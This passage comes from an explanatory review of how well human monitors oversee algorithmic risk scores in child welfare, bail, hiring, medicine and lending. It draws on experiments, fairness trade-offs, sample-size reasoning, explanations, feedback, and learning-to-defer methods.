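We also can't be sure that the workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. A worker who decided from the call and the family's records, without looking at the score, would also investigate high-risk families whatever number the software displayed. But the workers did not ignore the tool entirely, since they investigated 58% of the highest-risk calls before the county introduced it and 71% afterwards, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. Perhaps they followed the score when the call was unclear and ignored it when they already had a firm opinion.

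### Why both results can be true

The call workers seem to be good monitors, while most of the bail judges seem to be bad ones. One reason is that they faced different kinds of error. The fault in Allegheny County gave the tool wrong inputs, but the workers still had the correct records on their computers. They had also heard the call, and many had learned to judge these records before the tool existed. A bail judge who suspects that the algorithm has misjudged a defendant usually has no correct assessment to compare with the algorithm's.

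The studies also measure different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether people override wrong scores more often than correct ones, while Angelova and colleagues test whether overrides improve decisions overall. Overall improvement is much harder to achieve when most outputs are correct.

Workers overrode 43% of the wrong mandatory labels and 34% of all mandatory labels. If every override of a correct label counts as a mistake, about 40% of the labels would have had to be wrong for most overrides to be right. The true share of wrong labels was probably much lower, because the displayed score was usually equal or close to the correct one. By this count, the workers may have done more harm than good even though they had some ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones.

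But that way of counting is too harsh on the workers. The score estimates only a family's long-term risk, and the county expects workers to consider other things too, such as any recent investigation of the family. Closing a call can therefore be a good decision even when its label is correct. The study shows that the workers' decisions were fairly robust when the software failed. It doesn't show whether their overrides helped when the software was working, as it usually would be.

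De-Arteaga and colleagues also measure error against the score the model would have given with correct inputs, which may itself have been a poor estimate of the danger to the child. If the model underestimated the danger in a certain kind of family even with correct inputs, their comparison would count its score as correct.

### A randomised trial with a different result

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids some of these difficulties because the researchers randomly chose which cases came with a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. The judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without a deposit. In about half the cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, together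 with a recommendation.

Because of randomisation, the trial can show how much the scores changed the number of mistakes, even though missing outcomes leave the total unknown. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives that bond to 600 of these well-behaved people in the half with scores and to 590 in the half without, then ten fewer of them had to pay bail in the half with scores.

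The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 76% when the judge had, but the scores made no significant difference to the accuracy of those decisions.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. The outcome is missing only where the judge demanded cash bail and the algorithm recommended a signature bond, which was less than 10% of cases. Whatever they assumed about those cases, the judge made significantly fewer mistakes by overriding some recommendations than the court would have made by following them all, at least for missed court dates and new violent crimes.

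This is the opposite of the result in the mid-Atlantic city, yet judges in the two places overrode their algorithms about equally often:

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations of the lenient option that judges overrode | 12% | 11% |
| Recommendations of the strict option that judges overrode | 54% | 48% |
| Cases where the algorithm recommended the strict option | 16% | 35% |
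| Cases where the defendant got the strict option | 17% | 26% |

The strict option is detention in the city and cash bail in Dane County.

The last two rows suggest an explanation. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail much more often than the judge wanted it. Ben-Michael and colleagues' main comparison counts cash bail as a mistake whenever the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, and gives this mistake the same weight as releasing someone who misbehaves. Only 18% of the defendants missed a court date. Even if the defendants for whom only the algorithm recommended cash bail were twice as likely as average to miss one, most would have turned up, so most of the extra bail would count as mistakes.

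The judge may therefore have beaten the algorithm mainly by being more lenient, without better predicting who would misbehave. Angelova and colleagues remove this kind of advantage by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Both comparisons are useful. A court deciding whether to follow a particular set of recommendations needs to know if they are too strict, as they were in Dane County, where the judge's overrides corrected for that. But the court could achieve some of the same improvement by changing the algorithm's cut-off.

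Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments in judicial decisions. The other field evidence in their review is weaker. A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of courts and other agencies that started using risk assessments. It found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The studies also measured the effect of introducing a tool, not whether the judges who overrode it were right.

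Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in this literature that judges rely too much on algorithms. Judges do override them often, but a judge who rejects half of the recommendations for cash bail could still be wrong to follow the other half.

### Hiring, medicine and sentencing

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could hire people against an algorithm's recommendation. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. Comparing managers avoids the need to know how rejected applicants would have performed. If managers choosing from similar applicants overrode recommendations because they had useful private information, those who did so most often should have hired better employees than the rest.

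Among the bail judges, however, the override rate had no clear connection with accuracy, so a high rate is not a reliable sign of a bad monitor. One possible reason the judges differed from the managers is that some managers acted on every hunch, whereas the better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm equally often but based on different facts.

In medicine, a written guideline often takes the place of the algorithm. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied doctors who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. If the doctors had good reasons, the patients for whom they made exceptions should have responded differently to the treatment. The researchers found no such difference for most of the exceptions, and many of the doctors chose no better than random. This is close to the result for the bail judges, although a doctor may have known something about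 a patient that the data did not record.

Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines. Doctors presumably want the best treatment for themselves and their families, so some of these departures may reflect expertise. But they could also reflect overconfidence, and we can't tell which from the lower rate of adherence alone.

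In Agarwal and colleagues' 2023 study, radiologists did not generally benefit from an algorithm's predictions, but they became more accurate when they also received contextual information. We would expect this if people contribute most when they have facts of their own to add. But the study measured the effect of giving radiologists advice, so it doesn't show how many of the algorithm's correct answers they rejected.

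Of these cases, sentencing is the one where it is hardest to tell whether overrides improve decisions. In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment that recommended keeping some low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often overrode it and that its influence decreased over time. An offender's age, marital status and employment helped predict when judges would be more lenient than the tool suggested. Race also predicted overrides, which tended towards longer sentences for Black offenders.

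Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to keep people out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If the judges had good reasons for imprisoning them, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

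Even a perfect estimate would not show whether these overrides were mistakes. Virginia's legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, and the judges' overrides worked against that. But a sentencing judge may also consider what an offender deserves and whether the punishment will deter others. A judge who gives those aims a lot of weight could accept all the tool's predictions and still override many of its recommendations.

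## Can a monitor recognise and correct discrimination?

When Virginia's judges overrode the state's sentencing tool, they tended to give Black offenders longer sentences. Overrides can therefore add discrimination as well as remove it. Removing it is hard because a monitor can rarely tell from a single file that an algorithm discriminates, and because people disagree about what fairness requires.

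### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. A lending program discriminates directly if it lowers an applicant's score because she is a woman.

Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A program that takes points off for part-time work will lower more women's scores than men's, even if it has no information about the applicant's sex. Whether this is discrimination depends on how well the bank can justify the rule.

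The closest terms in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) informally defines disparate treatment as intentional, a description that fits a prejudiced loan officer better than a program.

Computer scientists have their own versions of these ideas, which *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) summarises for lawyers. Individual fairness requires similar predictions for people with the same attributes, while group fairness requires proportionally similar outcomes for groups such as men and women. A monitor can sometimes check individual fairness by comparing two files, but cannot check group fairness that way.

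An output can be accurate and still discriminate. Suppose that, among applicants with the same kind of file, 22% of women and 18% of men default, and that the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%. A program that uses the applicant's sex will refuse these women and approve the men. Its estimates are correct, and more precise than those of a program that ignores sex, but it refuses each woman a loan that a man with the same file would get. A monitor who only checks whether the predictions come true will let all of these refusals stand.

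### Why fairness measures conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias. As *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) recounts, COMPAS was more likely to overstate the risk of Black defendants and to understate the risk of white defendants. The tool's developer replied that its predictions were accurate regardless of race. According to *Reprogramming Fairness*, both claims were true, and the tool could not have been fair in both senses.

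A lending example shows why. A program sorts applicants into a low-risk class, of whom 10% would default, and a high-risk class, of whom 50% would. The bank approves everyone in the first class and refuses everyone in the second. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk applicants, whom the bank approves | 600 | 500 |
| High-risk applicants, whom the bank refuses | 400 | 500 |
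| Applicants who would default | 260 | 300 |
| Applicants who would repay | 740 | 700 |
| Refusals among those who would repay | 200 (27%) | 250 (36%) |

The program's scores are calibrated in both groups, which means that among people in either group with a predicted risk of 50%, about half would default, and likewise for every other score. The bank could therefore say that it treats equal risks equally. But it approves 60% of group A and only 50% of group B, and it refuses a larger share of the good borrowers in group B.

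Both gaps arise because group B has more high-risk applicants. Half of these applicants would repay, so the bank also turns away more good borrowers from group B. The bank could close the first gap by approving 100 more people from group B, but it would then lend to some people in group B while refusing people in group A with the same estimated risk. As long as the groups' default rates differ, a program that makes any errors cannot both give scores that mean the same thing in each group and make each kind of mistake equally often in each.

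People who favour equal treatment of equal risks can argue that a bank isn't responsible for the difference in default rates. People who favour equal approval rates can reply that discrimination may have caused the difference, for example if employers pay members of group B less. More data about defaults would not settle this disagreement. Unless the bank chooses between these standards, two officers could override decisions on different files in the name of fairness, and each could regard the other's overrides as discriminatory.

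### How many files it takes to notice a gap

Even if the bank chooses equal approval rates as its standard, the officer may not notice that the program approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. Approval rates also differ by chance, so she needs to see enough files to tell whether chance explains the gap.

Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting the gap when there is one. The second figure is called the power of the test. The number of files she needs from each group is then

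n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)²,

which comes to about 385. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the positions on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket measures how much individual approvals vary, and the last is the size of the gap.

An officer who reviews 20 files a week, half from each group, would need about nine months to see 770 files. If only one applicant in ten belongs to group B, she would need about 2,170 files, which would take more than two years. If the gap were five percentage points instead of ten, with approval rates of 55% and 50%, she would need about 1,560 files from each group.

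Her impression after a month or two is unreliable. With 40 files from each group, she has about a one in five chance of seeing at least as many approvals in group B as in group A. She would also have to know which group each applicant belongs to, and many application forms do not ask about ethnic origin. A bank that combines the decisions of all its officers could find the gap much sooner.

Finding the gap would not tell the officer which refusals to reverse. The 500 refused applicants in group B all have the same estimated risk, and half of them would repay. The bank could close the gap in several ways, with very different effects on the number of correct decisions:

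| How the bank closes the gap | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Approves 100 more people from group B, chosen at random | 0 |
| Approves 100 more people from group B, of whom 80 will repay | +60 |
| Refuses 100 more people from group A, chosen at random | −80 |

Approval rates are equal in every row. To achieve the result in the second row, the officer needs information the program lacks, or must at least read the files better than the program does. Otherwise, the officer can only change the totals, and changing the program's cut-off for group B would do the same. Either method would treat people differently because of their group, which may be direct discrimination.

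An officer can find direct discrimination by a program more easily if she can change the applicant's sex in the file and run the program again. If the recommendation changes, she knows that the program discriminated and which output to correct. This test works only if the program uses sex as an input, and it would not detect a penalty for part-time work.

### When professionals know that a system discriminates

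A monitor who learns that a system discriminates still has to act on it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would do so. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The experiment had three stages:

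1. The researchers asked 528 members of the public to play the part of applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also decided how much of a hypothetical loan to pay back, which affected their real earnings.
2. The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" systems used six facts about each applicant: gender, nationality, age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality.
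3. The professionals chose between two applicants in each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair system's grades, and a third saw the generic system's. They earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more of the loan.

The generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic. In the researchers' example screen, a man gets two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs, whereas discrimination at work is hardly ever this visible.

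Participants nevertheless followed the generic system as often as the fair one, and followed neither very closely. Even when a system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a longer report by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), the two groups also rated their systems as equally fair, although the researchers had told one group that its system could lead them to discriminate.

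The longer report also compares what participants achieved with what they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation:

| | Bankers: average points repaid | HR professionals: average sums solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chose without a system | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chose with the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Would have got by following the fair system | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Chose with the generic system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
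| Would have got by following the generic system | 119.8 | 64.8 |

The participants' own choices were about as good as random ones. They would have done best by following the discriminatory system, because gender and nationality helped to predict performance in these tasks. Leaving out this information reduced the systems' accuracy from about 91.5% to 84.5%. These figures may be too high, since the researchers trained and evaluated the systems on the same small group of applicants. Even so, this is a real example of a more accurate system that is also more discriminatory.

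The payment scheme therefore gave participants a reason to accept discriminatory recommendations. Many real jobs do the same. A bank, for example, usually rewards its staff for profitable loans. But the scheme makes the experiment a poor test of what monitors would do if their employer asked them to prevent discrimination and rewarded them for it. The study shows that a warning and the freedom to choose are not enough to prevent discrimination. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

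### What happened to women and Italians

The systems influenced whom participants chose, even though participants followed them loosely. Without a system, participants favoured women over men with similar characteristics. With the fair system, this preference disappeared. The 2024 paper reports that the generic system turned it into a preference for men, but the detailed results in the 2025 report show this reversal only among male participants. Across all participants, the generic system reduced the bias against men without reversing it.

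If a hiring system favours men and the person monitoring it favours women, the two biases can offset each other and bring the numbers of men and women chosen closer to equality. An employer who looked only at the final choices could miss that both the system and the person are discriminating, and that an individual applicant may still lose a job because of gender.

The generic system also made participants less likely to choose Italian applicants. The fair system did not help Italians the way it had helped men. German participants were biased against Italians when they decided alone and remained so with a system that ignored nationality. The participants could still see each applicant's nationality on the screen.

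The "fair" system left out gender and nationality but could still discriminate indirectly, because it used income, which may differ between men and women for reasons unrelated to how well they add up numbers. The researchers had first tried adjusting the training data to reduce bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. Some of the experts who discussed the study with them doubted that excluding protected characteristics guarantees fairness.

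Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair system to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic system more often when it matched their preferences. This has some support, because people who said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them. But these preferences had about the same influence on participants who had no system, so the systems neither stopped people from acting on their preferences nor clearly increased the influence of those preferences.

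The researchers had suspected that even a fair system might make discrimination more precise. In their example, a woman's work would be of quality 7 and a man's of quality 6, and a biased employer will hire the man unless the woman is better by at least 2. With an accurate system, he sees that the difference is only 1 and hires the man. Without it, he might misjudge the two as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment found no sign of this effect, but participants relied on the systems so little that it could hardly have appeared.

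The researchers then interviewed 13 participants who had volunteered. Most did not know whether their employer had an organised way of preventing discrimination. Several said they would follow company policy even if it conflicted with their own view of what was fair. One remarked that a bank exists to make money, not to help people. Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

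We can't tell from thirteen volunteers how common these attitudes are. But their comments suggest that a monitor might recognise discrimination and leave it alone because she thinks correcting it is not her decision.

### How monitors add their own bias

The professionals' bias against Italians was their own, since the fair system did not use nationality. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) looked for the same kind of bias by race. In June 2018, they asked 554 people online to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants. One group saw only a description of each defendant, including race, and the other also saw a risk score that did not use race.

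Because both groups judged defendants from the same set of 500, Green and Chen could measure how far the score moved people's estimates:

I = (t − c)/(r − c).

Here c is the average estimate without the score, r is the score, and t is the average estimate of people who saw the score. This is much like the weight of advice, but calculated from the averages of two groups.

When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it influenced them more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). When it was lower, its influence was the same for both groups. The higher scores raised people's estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that was not quite statistically significant when Green and Chen counted each defendant once.

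The direction in which people departed from the score also differed by race:

| Participant's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same as the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

People changed the score in 59.2% of cases for each race, but the changes went in different directions. An auditor who looked only at how often people changed the score would find no difference.

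Much of this difference seems to come from counting the same facts twice. Participants tended to raise the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions or an earlier failure to appear in court, although the score already took these into account. Black defendants in the data had more of them on average. Once Green and Chen controlled for such facts, race was not significantly associated with departures from the score. This looks more like indirect than direct discrimination. But high scores still had a stronger influence for Black defendants after the same kind of adjustment.

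A monitor could therefore treat Black defendants worse without meaning to, by reacting to a long criminal record. She might even believe she was adding something the algorithm had missed.

The score still did more good than harm in this experiment. Among defendants who went on to behave, people without the score rated 17.7% as high-risk and people with it rated 14.8%. This error rate fell by about the same proportion for Black and white defendants, but people who saw the score wrongly rated 18.3% of the Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 9.0% of the white defendants. The score alone made this error for 10.1% of all the defendants who behaved, so people would have made fewer of these errors by copying it.

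Participants also rated how fair the score was, but their ratings were unrelated to how unequally it had treated the Black and white defendants they saw. This is unsurprising, because detecting even a ten-point gap in approvals takes hundreds of files, and participants could learn very little about a difference in error rates from 25 defendants.

These were lay people, and experienced officials might behave differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested both groups in the Netherlands. They call following an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype "selective adherence". In an experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so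 the problem was not specific to algorithms.

The effect did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. Officials may be better at resisting stereotypes, or they may have been unusually careful for a while because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Gaudeul and colleagues cite the study among research showing that people rely on AI selectively, but the evidence is mixed for the people most likely to work as monitors in government.

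### What explanations reveal

An explanation might help a monitor notice discrimination, for example by listing the facts that lowered an applicant's score. The problem is obvious if the list includes "woman", but if it includes "part-time work", the monitor has to know that more women than men work part-time, and then judge whether the penalty is justified.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people detect bias when the system used a protected characteristic, but not when the bias came from another fact correlated with one. In both situations, explanations also tended to make people agree more with the system's biased predictions. So explanations may help people recognise discrimination without helping them correct it.

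Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found a similar problem when people guessed someone's occupation from a short biography. An AI system recommended an answer, with an explanation that highlighted the words that had influenced it. When the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job but obviously connected with gender, people overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, people accepted more of the system's stereotyped mistakes.

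Suppose the system classifies a female professor as a schoolteacher. If the display highlights "she", the reader becomes suspicious and may correct the mistake. If it highlights "students", the same mistake looks reasonable. But "she" would make the reader just as suspicious of a correct recommendation about a woman who really is a schoolteacher. Schoeffer and his co-authors found that the explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. In the terms of signal detection theory, the highlighted words changed only people's threshold for overriding a recommendation.

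The final decisions can still become fairer. If most of a system's mistakes follow a stereotype, a monitor who is generally suspicious of stereotyped recommendations will correct some of those mistakes, but will also overturn some correct recommendations. However, the result depends on which words the explanation shows, so a developer could make a biased system look reasonable by removing the most obviously gendered words from the explanation, or from the system's inputs, while leaving other words that carry the same information.

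### Child-welfare workers who narrowed a racial gap

The best-known evidence that monitors can reduce discrimination comes from the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where workers had also coped fairly well with faulty scores. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) interviewed some of the workers and compared four years of the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% under the workers.

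The hotline workers told the researchers that they looked at a family's whole situation and made allowances for the algorithm's limitations. They could use the call and the family's records, whereas the HR professionals and bankers in the experiment saw six facts about each applicant and had no one to talk to.

The comparison is hypothetical because the algorithm never decided alone. It only gives a score, so researchers have to assume a rule that turns the score into a decision, and a different rule could produce a different gap. But the researchers' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reports that the basic finding held up when the county supplied updated data.

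A gap smaller than the algorithm's may still be no smaller than the gap before the algorithm was introduced. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection unrelated to Corrêa and colleagues' article of the same name, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations among children with low scores. One possible reason is that workers who saw a low score for a Black child compared that child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

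The two findings are compatible, since workers may correct an algorithm that rates too many Black families as high-risk, while the algorithm corrects workers who are too suspicious of low-risk Black families. *Better Together* warns that its result may not hold in places with different families or for workers with different beliefs and training. The workers in that study said they cared about equality, but the interviews with the bankers suggest that other monitors may not.

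*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the Allegheny workers as having reduced bias by overriding "erroneous decisions". The smaller gap does not prove that those decisions were erroneous because, as in the lending example, a gap can narrow whether correct decisions increase or decrease. Workers could have narrowed it by closing calls about Black children who were safe, which would be an improvement, but also by closing calls about Black children who were in danger or by investigating more white families without good reason.

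Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear than their results on the racial gap. One difficulty, as with the faulty scores, is that nobody visits the families whose calls the workers close.

The algorithm may also predict the wrong outcome, since going into care and being reported again both depend on how other people treat the family. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily than white families for the same conduct, a Black child with a high score will often be reported again, as predicted, even when the child is in no greater danger. A worker who overrides that score then appears to have made a mistake, although she may have judged the child's safety correctly.

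## Which arrangements make overrides more selective?

A bank can prevent harmful overrides by telling its loan officers to intervene less, but they will then miss more errors. Overrides become more selective only if officers get better at distinguishing wrong outputs from correct ones, or if they no longer receive the files they judge badly. The bank can give officers better information, choose which files they see, or set rules for overrides and check the results.

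### Explanations and feedback

An officer who knows how an algorithm reaches its answers may be able to work out where it will fail. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) tested this idea with 1,263 people in an online guessing game. *Of Discussions, Beliefs, and Algorithms* (Biermann, 2024) describes the game in more detail.

Participants saw 16 pictures, each containing between 942 and 3,084 dots, and had a minute per picture to guess the number. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled the result up to the whole picture. Its estimates were much too low because all three areas were near the edges, where the dots were less dense than in the middle.

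One group saw the three areas marked on the picture, with a short text about the method. Another learned the true number after each round. A third group got both kinds of help, and a fourth got neither. The first three groups compare with the fourth as follows:

| | How closely people followed the algorithm | Accuracy of their revised guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Less closely | No better, possibly worse |
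| True number after each round | Slightly less closely | Better |
| Both | Least closely | About the same |

The explanation helped people recognise that the algorithm was biased, but their guesses did not improve. The three researchers reported in 2022 that the guesses got worse. Biermann was more cautious in 2024, because the harm was much smaller when he left out extremely small guesses.

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, concludes that spotting a bad recommendation and correcting it are separate skills. Someone who realises that an estimate is too low still has to decide how much to add, and the explanation doesn't include that amount. After a few rounds, participants who see the true numbers can tell roughly how far the algorithm falls short each time.

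Another 302 people got both the explanation and the true numbers, but every second picture they saw had evenly spread dots, which made the algorithm's estimates accurate. Biermann found that their guesses were closer to the algorithm's estimates on those pictures than on the others. This may reflect selective intervention, but a participant who ignored the algorithm and guessed fairly well would also end up closer to it whenever it was right. The two kinds of picture were also easy to tell apart, which is rarely true of good and bad recommendations in loan files.

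Feedback helped in this game, but it hurt the performance of the people who predicted defendants' behaviour for Green and Chen. This is probably because people who learn the true number of dots can tell how large their error was and in which direction, whereas they can tell neither from a single default. Loan officers also learn only whether a borrower defaulted, and they wait months or years to find out. They never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

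A bank could give its officers more useful feedback by pooling cases. It might tell an officer that 22 of the 50 applicants she approved against the program's advice defaulted. Walter expects feedback to work best where the algorithm, task, data and decision-maker stay the same.

### Showing how uncertain a score is

Information about a system's confidence made no significant difference, on average, in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Such information might help an officer focus her scepticism on the less reliable scores, because a predicted risk of 30% looks equally precise whether the program has learned from thousands of similar applicants or from three.

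*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions, based on the fact that two equally good models can disagree about the same person. The researchers trained two models to predict whether a selective American university would admit an applicant, one on a single year of applications and the other on two. Both gave each applicant a score from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and those scores were about two points apart on average. Admissions officers saw only one of the two scores, which the researchers picked at random.

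Where the models disagreed, the university admitted 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance. But the university admitted so few people that the data are also consistent with the higher score raising an applicant's chance of admission by about one percentage point, a relative increase of roughly a quarter.

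So the officers' decisions probably reflected little of this arbitrary variation. The officers had recommendation letters that the models did not use, and the university offered the scores mainly as a hint about which applications to read first. But officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result. The officers in the experiment also never learned that another model disagreed, so it does not show whether displaying uncertainty would have helped them. The university could find out by showing some officers both scores. The models disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the range, where an officer's attention is probably most valuable.

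### Deciding before seeing the output

If officers anchor on the program's recommendation, the bank could hide it until they have made their own decision. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before they saw the assessment, and the other half afterwards. In the third case, the shares who gave the right answer were:

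| | Judged first | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, without the assessment on the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or change the assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first gave much better first judgements, but many people then abandoned them. The remaining gap of nine percentage points is within chance.

The published figures imply that, of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong assessment, while 32 chose "medium". Those 32 seem to have lost confidence in a correct judgement and settled on a compromise. A loan officer who can only approve or refuse has no middle option, so the effect on her might be smaller or larger.

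Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer witness statements. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. After seeing the AI's assessment, about 30% of each group decided all three correctly, so the order again made no measurable difference.

Judging first had better results in other experiments. In one by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which Agudo and colleagues describe, people who first judged the ingredients of a dish by themselves followed wrong AI advice less often. Among the formats that Green and Chen tested, people were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. Judging first may help in some tasks, but it does not reliably stop a wrong output from changing a correct judgement.

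This arrangement also takes a lot of the officer's time, because she has to work through every file as if there were no program. But it gives the bank a record of her independent judgements, which it needs to measure how well she uses the program.

The system can also use the monitor's first judgement to decide whether to advise her. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a system that learned to show its risk assessment mainly when the assessment was more accurate than the person's own prediction. People who always saw the advice responded to it only weakly and often failed to notice when it would have been especially useful. They also learned to imitate the algorithm in their first predictions. After enough exposure, the first judgements a bank relies on may therefore no longer be independent of the algorithm.

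### Passing selected files to a person

An officer who reviews a correct output might wrongly overturn it. Deferral therefore sends her only the files where her review is likely to do more good than harm.

Let m be the chance that the model is right about a file and p the chance that the officer is right. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision and C the cost of her review, including any delay for the applicant. The expected cost is (1 − m)L if the model decides and (1 − p)L + C if the officer does. The system should therefore pass her the file if

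p − C/L > m.

In other words, her chance of being right, less the cost of review, must exceed the model's. Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank €1,000 and a review costs €50, so that C/L is five percentage points:

| Applicant | Model's chance of being right | Officer's chance | Officer's chance less cost | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, long credit history | 95% | 90% | 85% | Model |
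| Self-employed, irregular income | 62% | 75% | 70% | Officer |
| Young, no credit history | 55% | 57% | 52% | Model |

The model's prediction is least certain for the young applicant, but the system should still decide her file itself, because the officer would be guessing too. A rule that sends the officer every uncertain file would waste her time here. If wrongly approving someone does more harm than wrongly refusing them, the system has to compare the expected harm of the two decisions instead of their chances of being right.

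The system has to learn both chances from past files. A simplified version of the training works like this:

1. The bank collects past files for which it knows both the right decision and what the officer decided.
2. For each file, the model can approve, refuse or pass.
3. The cost of a file is (1 − s) × (model's error) + s × (officer's error + C/L). Here s is 1 if the model passes the file and 0 if it decides. An error counts as 1 and a right decision as 0.
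4. A computer adjusts the model, a little at a time, to reduce the total cost.

Across many similar files, the average loss is 1 − p + C/L when the model passes and 1 − m when it decides. The model with the lowest total loss therefore follows the rule above.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel called this approach "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). In practice, programmers replace the 0s and 1s with a smoother measure of error, because a model cannot improve in small steps if its score only jumps from wrong to right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass" as an extra answer and use a smoother measure that still leads to the correct rule given enough data.

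Training a model this way does little to improve its decisions on the files it passes on to the officer, so the bank can't simply let the model decide those files if the officer leaves.

### When the system misjudges the person

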